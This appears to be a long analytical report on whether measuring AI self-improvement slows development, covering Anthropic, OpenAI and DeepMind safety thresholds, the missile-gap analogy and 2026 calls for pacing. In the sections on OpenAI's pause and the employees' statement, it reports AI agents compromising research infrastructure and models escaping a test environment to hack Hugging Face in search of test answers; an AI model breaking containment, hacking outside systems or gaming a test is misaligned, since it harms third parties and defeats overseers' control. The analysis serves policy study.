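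Eisenhower's administration had U-2 spy plane photographs that cast doubt on the missile gap, but *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, from the National Park Service, explains that officials could not say so publicly without exposing the spying. The photographs did not settle the matter even in private. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the first successful Corona spy satellite narrowed the uncertainty in August 1960, but definitive proof that Siberia was not full of missiles came only from a satellite mission in late 1961.

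As late as September 6, 1961, estimates within the U.S. government ranged from "a few" Soviet launchers to 125, according to a State Department document. Later that month, a new joint estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number at 10 to 25. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented again, estimating about 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the true figure as four.

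American leaders now knew they were ahead, but they kept building missiles. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written in late September, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put Soviet strength at 25 to 50 launchers. The United States already had 122 ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles. McNamara still recommended having 1,887 by 1967, including 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines.

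Some of Kennedy's advisers thought this was too many. Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that most of the plan's reviewers believed it exceeded purely military needs, particularly given the latest intelligence. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and others had thought the numbers were at least twice what they should have been. Yet six years later the country had exactly 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 Polaris launchers, according to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* (1967).

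One reason is that McNamara was planning for the missiles the Soviet Union might have in the mid-1960s, not the ones it had in 1961. This was reasonable. The State Department has published an estimate that 105 to 120 Soviet launchers were operational by October 1963, close to what the intelligence agencies had predicted two years earlier. The agencies had found 18 launch complexes by then. The Soviet Union had started work on all of them before December 1961, so they can't have been a response to most of the American build-up that followed.

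McNamara also planned for the worst plausible case. In an October 1963 comment published by the State Department, Kaysen looked at six pessimistic assumptions behind the Pentagon's plans. Even if each had a 50% chance of being true, all six would be true together only one time in 64. A developer could overestimate a competitor in the same way by assuming that its algorithms, chips, staff and unreleased models are all as good as they could possibly be.

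The better intelligence may still have prevented an even larger build-up. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569 missiles by 1967, nearly twice as many as McNamara did, and he argued that the extra ones would add little. He relied mainly on calculations of how many targets the missiles could destroy, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint came from knowing the true Soviet numbers.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities. The timing gives some reason to doubt this. By their own figures, the United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961, when it learned the truth about Soviet capabilities, and more than 1,000 by 1965, so nearly all of the expansion came afterwards. An honest disclosure in 1957 might have worked better, before fear of a gap had helped elect a president and the factories were ready.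 By late 1961, the Pentagon was expanding Minuteman production to more than 60 missiles a month.

The atomic bomb project followed a similar course, starting out of fear of a rival and continuing after that rival was no longer a threat. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take nuclear weapons seriously, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. But according to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

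If AI developers behave similarly, disclosure is much more useful early than late. A figure that corrects an exaggerated fear could keep a company from signing a ten-year data-centre contract, but it would do less once the company had signed. Companies that exaggerate their acceleration to impress customers or investors also risk repeating Khrushchev's mistake. He hoped his boasts would make the United States more accommodating, but they gave a richer competitor a reason to outbuild him. The race models exclude this possibility because they fix each side's resources in advance.

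### Rivals' reactions in 2026

In 2026, the most visible way AI companies reacted to rivals' disclosures was to publish more of their own internal figures. Anthropic and OpenAI each released several sets between June and December, and Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve after OpenAI had published one. The sequence suggests that each company felt some pressure to match the other, though both also had customers, investors and governments to satisfy.

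If this continues, each developer would know roughly where the others stood, which could fix the one-sidedness of METR's assessment. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that this would be safer if luck still played a large part in AI research, and more dangerous if a small lead were now enough to win. The two companies also reportedly compete over METR's time-horizon scores, which gives both a reason to improve at long software tasks.

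It is much harder to tell whether any company became less careful because of a rival's figures. A company would decide in private to shorten a round of safety tests, and would be unlikely to blame a competitor's blog post. The ambition to automate research also predates Anthropic's June essay on self-improvement. In August, Booth's (2026) Time article *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* described Anthropic, OpenAI and others as racing to automate AI research. The race was therefore still under way two months after the essay, but that doesn't show that the essay sped it up.

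Outsiders could look for an effect by comparing how long each developer tested its models before release, shortly before and shortly after a rival's disclosure. If testing times fell after reports that a rival was close but not after reports that it was far behind, that would support the race models. There have been few such disclosures, and testing times also vary with a model's size and purpose, so it would take several years to detect anything but a very large effect.

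Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A report that a rival has sped up gives it no reason to slow down, and may give it a reason not to. Evidence that a rival had stopped would give it a reason, but Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It also thinks that pausing alone would mainly change which company was in front.

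American AI companies disclose more about their internal work than Chinese companies do. The four developers that gave METR access to their most capable internal models were all American. Chinese companies and officials can read METR's conclusions, but American officials can't learn from them how fast Chinese developers are speeding up. American officials can test the models that Chinese companies release and estimate how many chips those companies have, which leaves them with the problem that Forethought describes.

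An official in Beijing who reads that Anthropic has doubled its pace might decide that China can't catch up and should focus on using AI instead of racing to the frontier, or that it has to hurry before the gap widens. Any decision by the US or Chinese government is hard to link to a published measurement, because the two were competing over AI long before METR studied Anthropic.

American officials are in some ways where the CIA was before the Corona satellites. They can estimate what Chinese developers could do with their chips, but it is much harder to know what those developers are actually doing. The missile gap suggests that the highest estimates will come from whoever benefits from a larger budget. A Chinese developer might lower those estimates by letting a trusted outsider measure its pace, but only if Americans believed the result and the true figure was lower than they feared.

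## Whether developers slow down when their own measurements reach a limit

A developer with no reason to slow down for a rival can still set limits for itself in advance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy with safety thresholds for AI research. If these policies work, measuring self-improvement should slow it when it becomes dangerous, and publishing the measurement lets outsiders check whether the company followed its policy. In 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold but did not announce a pause. OpenAI did pause some of its training, but for reasons that had little to do with self-improvement.

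### How a threshold should work

A developer identifies a situation it doesn't want to enter unprepared, such as AI research moving too fast for people to check. It picks a measurement that should rise before that happens and sets a threshold low enough to leave time to react. It must then keep measuring and make someone responsible for declaring that the threshold has been reached. After that, the developer continues the risky work only if it has certain safeguards, and otherwise stops until it does.

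A threshold can serve its purpose without slowing progress, by prompting a company to start on safeguards sooner. Suppose the threshold is twice the old pace of progress, and a company has just reached it. Its pace is rising each month by a tenth of the old pace, and it thinks it needs new safeguards before it reaches three times the old pace, so it has ten months. If it takes three months to confirm the measurement and then nine to build the safeguards, it will be two months late and will have to pause for that long. If it starts building at once, it will finish with a month to spare and won't have to pause.

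A threshold is also useless if it is set on a test that no longer registers gains in capability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests had stopped registering such gains.

### What the three developers' thresholds require

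Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives two ways of meeting the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in which Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. That pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend is likely to lead to even faster progress.

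Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that pace, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9²). Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough to double the pace.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out similar thresholds. The table gives their 2025 versions.

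| Developer | Threshold for AI research | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason | Security, monitoring and alignment projects; a delay only if certain conditions about competitors hold |
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security |
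| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | AI research is fully automatic, or a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security and a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable |
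| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still tighter security and the same kind of review |

OpenAI sets the firmest consequence, a halt, but also the highest threshold. The fivefold speed-up in its "Critical" level is far more than the doubling in the pace of progress that METR thinks Anthropic has reached. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

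Anthropic regards its threshold, double the old pace, as an early warning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August report, quotes Anthropic as being most concerned about AI improving by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. If the old pace was a ninefold gain a year, as in the policy's example, progress only about 3.1 times as fast would produce a thousandfold gain. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would produce a gain of about 59,000 times (9⁵), well inside that range. A warning at double the old pace therefore makes sense, but it may not come very early. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace had already roughly tripled, although METR measured the pace with a benchmark index rather than this kind of calculation.

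By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have finished ambitious research projects on security. It also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from the models. It plans to test its models' alignment systematically and publish the findings, with outside review.

In the policy, Anthropic also recommends a more demanding standard to the whole industry. A developer at this stage should be able to make a strong argument that spies backed by leading states, malicious insiders (up to and including the chief executive) and the AI models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic won't commit to meeting that standard alone. But it promises to delay development for this purpose if it has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close to one. If it has strong evidence that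 every competitor at this level has strong safety measures, it also promises to delay until it matches them.

Under these conditions, whether Anthropic slows down depends on what it knows about its rivals. When OpenAI publishes figures showing that its own research is speeding up, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that it is alone, which helps release it from its first promise. The second promise would bind Anthropic if its competitors published convincing evidence of their safeguards, which acceleration figures don't provide.

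### How Anthropic reached its threshold

Anthropic's promise was stronger until February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't provide them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

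Anthropic repeated its usual objection to pausing alone and added that a developer that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research. The company also had the right to change the old policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider, points out that earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Still, the change removed the direct link between a measurement and a pause shortly before the measurement became important.

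Anthropic then revised the definition of the threshold in April and again in July. The July change dealt with a case in which AI doubles the pace of progress compared with a world without AI, but progress is only about as fast as before. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so the index would now rise by only 8 points a year without AI, but with AI it rises by 16. Anthropic decided that such a case doesn't meet the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

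This is a sensible way to define the start of runaway self-improvement. But a company in that position would already rely on AI for half its progress, and its staff might find the AI's work just as hard to check. The revision took effect on July 8, and the August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. Anthropic narrowed the threshold at a time when, by its private estimate, AI had nearly doubled the speed of its research.

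Anthropic published the report on August 14. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the public statement that research was not yet twice as fast, although the private estimate was just below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which partly supports its wording, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

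Other evidence in the August report better supported Anthropic's claim that it had not reached the threshold. One test measures how often a model finds the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, excluding those the Mythos Preview model already solved reliably. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released. On the capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Anthropic did not believe that AI had caused the earlier jump to Mythos Preview. AI's contribution to research speed was borderline, but the index gave weaker evidence that overall progress had doubled.

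Anthropic said in the August report that it was "not slowing development broadly", according to Axios' summary. It had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff were using the model heavily for coding and generating data. Keeping a model from the public does little to slow self-improvement if the people who build the next model can use it. It is also unclear whether the decision not to release Model 2 was a response to any measurement, since Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

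Over the autumn, Anthropic's published estimates rose from at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model, according to Mowshowitz. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. By the start of November, the company had warned investors in its amended prospectus that future models "may imminently meet" the threshold, but said its current models had not met it (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*).

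After METR's assessment came out on November 5, Cotra compared its estimate of about 1.9 times the old pace with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR said only that it was plausible the July models had crossed it. This was consistent with METR's rating of the risk from those models as low, because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises.

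Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, it said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day the company amended its prospectus again and said that it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy allows for this because it counts expected doublings as well as observed ones.

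The determination had few immediate consequences under the policy. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one it has concluded is over the threshold. The determination was about future models, so on a strict reading the requirement applies only once one of them arrives. The first promise to delay didn't clearly apply either, because Anthropic could hardly be sure that no rival was close. OpenAI had announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress towards a fully fledged AI researcher.

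*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the original October prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. It's therefore unsurprising that Anthropic reached its threshold without announcing a pause.

### OpenAI's pause

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran the isolated computing environments used in training, then restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, while its staff strengthened those environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended their monitoring. Other research continued, and some of the paused work resumed under tighter controls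 before the two weeks were up.

On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then imposed a second restriction, requiring staff to run Astra only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the number of chips it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

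These figures imply that reinforcement learning as a whole fell by only about 2%, even though work on the most advanced model fell by more than half. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the workloads it analysed. For a 17.2% rise in other work to replace 85% of Astra's losses, Astra-class models must have started with about 25.5 units and the others with 74.5. Astra-class models then lost 15.1 units, leaving 10.4, while the others gained 12.8, so the total fell to 97.7.

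The effect on progress was probably larger than 2%, since researchers presumably had reasons for preferring Astra. If the 12.8 units that moved to other models were only half as useful there, the loss would be about 9%. OpenAI published this comparison for only one week, so we can't tell whether the substitution would have lasted. Based on these figures, though, most of the work will probably move to other models if a company restricts one model and leaves its overall computing budget alone. OpenAI similarly writes that computing power under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

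The July pause is evidence that a frontier developer will accept some delay to deal with a concrete danger. The August restriction followed the sequence that a threshold policy describes, since OpenAI applied safeguards from an existing framework in response to a capability assessment. But that assessment measured hacking skill, and the pause began with a security breach, so neither was a response to how fast AI was improving itself. In the same post, OpenAI reported its acceleration figures and presented the research intern as a goal it had reached on time and the automated researcher as a goal for March 2028.

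After the breach, OpenAI's engineers knew which systems to repair and could tell when they had finished. If a company learns that its research has doubled in speed, it has nothing specific to repair and no obvious point at which to resume. Developers may therefore find it harder to pause over acceleration than over a breach, even when they take it just as seriously.

### The incentive to measure low

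If exceeding a threshold would delay a company's work or cost it money, the company has a reason to want a low measurement. This incentive can affect the result even if no one falsifies anything, because measuring acceleration takes many judgements. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic, depending on which reasonable method it used. A company that chose its method after seeing those results could have reported a ratio above or below 2.

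The burden of proof can matter as much as the method. Suppose a company estimates a speed-up of 1.97 times, with a standard error of 0.3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above the threshold of 2. A company that declares the threshold met only when it is 95% sure would wait for an estimate of about 2.5. If it instead had to act unless it was 95% sure that it was still below the threshold, it would act at about 1.5. The two rules give different results for any estimate between those figures.

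Anthropic has changed how it decides whether a threshold has been met. In October 2024 it began to require an affirmative case that its models were "sufficiently far" from each threshold. A private estimate just short of a doubling would have had trouble meeting that standard. Under the July 2026 wording, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is, although a doubling that Anthropic only expects also counts.

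Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or another frontier developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Conversely, he expects a company to act if a model is obviously dangerous but still below the threshold. If he is right, what happens depends on the companies' judgement and little on the thresholds themselves. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because a promise made in advance is supposed to hold when there is pressure to rationalise breaking it. The argument against this is that a badly drawn threshold could stop useful work for no benefit, and a company that could never loosen its rules would deliberately write weak ones.

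An outside reviewer can catch some of these problems. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative. The mistake favoured the company's conclusion, though it doesn't show that anyone was trying to get a low result, and nobody outside would have found it without access to the survey. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. It agreed that the risk from the models the report covered was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review.

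*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR with less information, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. Still, a reviewer who sees only a company's own account can test little beyond its reasoning.

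In its November determination, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, when it could have argued that it hadn't. This is weak evidence against the idea that companies measure low, because by then meeting the threshold didn't automatically trigger a pause, and the announcement appeared in a prospectus, where investors can sue a company for understating a risk. This suggests a trade-off in setting thresholds. The more severe the consequence of crossing one, the more it would slow a company that admitted to crossing, but the more reason the company has not to admit it. Having someone outside the company take the measurement would ease this trade-off, provided that the company couldn't choose the method.

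### Metrics without a limit

Most of the figures that companies publish about automation are not tied to any limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reviews what Anthropic and OpenAI disclose and finds that neither company has proposed values at which these metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic, for example, estimates that Claude led 26% of its research work in August. That share could rise to 40% or 80% without obliging the company to act, unless the overall pace of progress doubled or the models became able to replace the whole research staff.

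Choosing a number for the limit would be difficult. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that the paper cites, 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk of AI, but researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the "more decoupled" it becomes from the risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, a limit on the share of code that AI writes would be easy to check, but a company could cross it years before there was any risk of an intelligence explosion.

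The paper proposes a different kind of limit, based on whether people understand the work. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it, who could not use AI to answer. Together, the staff would have to show that they thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, and that they know the results well. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything.

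This would slow research only where people could no longer follow it, and nobody would have to agree on a dangerous rate of progress. The paper finds that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human reviewers write fewer comments per line. That is evidence that the problem exists, but not that audits would solve it. Staff might learn to prepare for the questions, or have AI explain the work to them just before an audit. Even a team that fully understood its work could be moving too fast for everybody else.

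### Staff and computing power for safety

Even a threshold that doesn't slow a company down could be worthwhile if it moved people and computing power to safety work. The clearest example of a shift in computing power comes from OpenAI, where most of the computing power in Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. However, the total was much reduced, the shift lasted less than three weeks, and the cause was again the security breach. OpenAI says it has since moved safety work to earlier stages of development and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These changes may last longer, but OpenAI gives no figures for the staff involved.

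Anthropic's threshold comes with a list of projects that require staff time. In August, Mowshowitz judged that the company was not close to completing them all. Anthropic had also begun to review models before staff could use them widely. It first let staff use Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls, which is a modest example of caution about a model's expected capabilities. However, the review was short and had to rely mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. AI monitors screened the models' internal work for misbehaviour, and people read about 50 of the most suspicious records a week.

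None of this shows whether a measurement of self-improvement led a company to spend more on safety than it would have otherwise. A list of projects may describe work that staff would have done anyway, and safety teams also grow when the whole company grows. A monthly breakdown of staff and computing power, like the one Anthropic has suggested developers track, would be better evidence. If the share devoted to safety at Anthropic rose after November 10 and no new incident explained it, the threshold would be a likely cause. If the share stayed flat while the company kept hiring, the determination probably had little effect beyond changing the prospectus.

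## Whether the evidence moves employees, the public and governments

Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold but did not announce a pause, so if measurement is going to slow AI down, it will have to do so through people who can put pressure on developers. Employees can refuse to do certain work, voters can make AI an election issue, and governments can write rules. In 2026 people in all these groups voiced alarm about the speed of AI. But the loudest warnings came from people inside the companies, who had the least to learn from a published figure, and American politicians mostly cited security breaches.

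### Who has the most to learn

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is already speeding up AI research substantially, while an engineer at a frontier developer puts the chance at 95%. Both read a report that would be four times as likely to appear if this were true as if it were false. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by four. The legislator's odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, which raises their probability by 21 percentage points to 31%. The engineer's probability rises by only 4 points, to about 99%, and wouldn't change at all if they had already seen the data behind the report.

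But people who know little can still be hard to persuade. A voter who starts at 1% ends up at 4%, an even smaller change than the engineer's. The people most likely to change their minds are outsiders who already take self-improvement half seriously, such as legislative staff, journalists and researchers in neighbouring fields. The calculation also assumes that everyone trusts the report equally, but outsiders have more reason to suspect that a company's figures are advertising.

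Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at frontier companies took the possibility of explosive growth more seriously than those at universities. This could be because insiders have better evidence, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join a frontier company. Seventeen of the 25 expected the most capable research systems to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. Almost all favoured transparency, though they disagreed about red lines. The researchers were interviewed only once, before the 2026 figures came out, so the study can't show whether those figures changed their minds.

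Insiders can be surprised too. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote in July 2026 that after three years of evaluating AI capabilities, "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Most employees see only part of their own company's research and very little of anyone else's.

A published figure can also affect people who already believe it. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who privately favour a slowdown, and each will say so only if at least 200 colleagues do. If each guesses that only 50 would speak up, they all stay silent. A report that everyone knows their colleagues have read could raise those guesses, even if nobody learns anything new about AI from it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing a joint statement on the pace of AI research, saying it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might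 need to coordinate.

### Anthropic's June essay and the employees' statement

Anthropic's essay on self-improvement relied more on measurement than any other prominent warning of the year. Besides figures on code and productivity, it described a test in which Claude rewrites the code that trains a small AI model so that it runs faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautioned that 52 is not a real-world speed-up in training, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

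Anthropic wrote that a credible pause would need rules about what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but it did not propose a trigger. It promised to research ways of verifying a slowdown and to organise conversations with policymakers and other companies. It didn't slow its own research. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the company as wanting AI developers to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Three months later, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*, a news story carried by The Times of Israel, described the June essay as a call "to slow or suspend development", which was a stronger message than Anthropic had sent.

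On July 28, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement Schulman signed. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. An early version had 1,171 signatures. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher count the next day, and the programmer Willison reported 1,324 in early August.

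As evidence, the signers said that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and added that nobody could predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. They gave no figures, so the statement rests on what developers expect of self-improvement rather than on a measurement of it. Many of the signers work on the AI systems themselves, so they didn't need Anthropic's June figures to form a view. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the June essay, signed the statement, as did several other founders of Anthropic.

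The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signers did not ask for a stop or a pause and disagreed with one another. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis. The thousand signatures therefore show wide support for being able to pace research, but much less support for doing so.

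Some signers, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, could have slowed part of the industry themselves. They said in the statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem and linked the growing support for a slowdown to the summer's leaps in capability. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

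A security breach makes it hard to say what prompted all this. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta who signed the statement, cited results on the same test as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. The statement does not mention the breach, and its organisers probably started work before the breach became public, since collecting a thousand signatures takes time.

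Politicians who supported the employees did mention security breaches. On August 4 the American congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the statement in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), citing models that had escaped and "indiscriminately hacked real-world organizations". He wanted mandatory rules, mainly to protect national security and critical infrastructure and to guard against biological threats. A country could adopt all of those protections without limiting automated research.

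A month later, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI safety asked developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. One state would struggle to limit the speed of a worldwide industry, and these lawmakers, who had already passed binding rules, asked the companies to agree on a pace instead.

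### A resignation and an essay in September

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He based his public warning on his account of what insiders believe and how they behave, rather than on a productivity figure.

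The resignation seems to have reached far more people than the June essay did. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, wrote that the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness" that week because of the resignation. People may find a researcher who gives up a job more convincing than a company with shares to sell, and a resignation is easier to understand than a capability index.

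Its direct effect on the pace of AI was probably tiny. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that a few days later Joe Benton, a former member of an Anthropic safety team, published his reasons for leaving. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race, and that if the researchers stop, "less conscientious people take their place". If that is right, resignations could make the companies less careful, unless the publicity leads others to act.

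Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) that two things had convinced him that the industry must slow down. He believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He was also worried by the Hugging Face breach, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task.

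Amodei's argument depends on both the breach, which shows how badly current models can behave, and the pace of progress, which determines how soon the same behaviour could cause a disaster. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. But he gave no ratio for the acceleration, and for evidence of self-improvement he linked to earlier accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic. He also had access to Anthropic's private data, so his change of mind didn't depend on a published figure.

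He said that in 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because safety researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough to be worth studying for those dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and other companies should do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government help.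 ABC News reports that he suggested the American government might grant waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed with Dario Amodei the same day. Altman promised to let in outside evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but reports from that weekend include no commitment from xAI. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic's hands. That suspicion gives outsiders a reason to trust the evidence less, though it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong.

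### The follow-up in November

On November 30, twenty days after Anthropic declared its threshold met, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which fits awkwardly with Anthropic's call in June for the option of a temporary pause.

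Anthropic also announced two steps of its own. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter AI: Reset to Zero, reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh adds, citing Reuters, that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

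The effect of such a wait depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one, and staff use the old model while they wait. In a wait of W days they do work that would have taken W/k days with the new model, so the time lost is

delay = W × (1 − 1/k)

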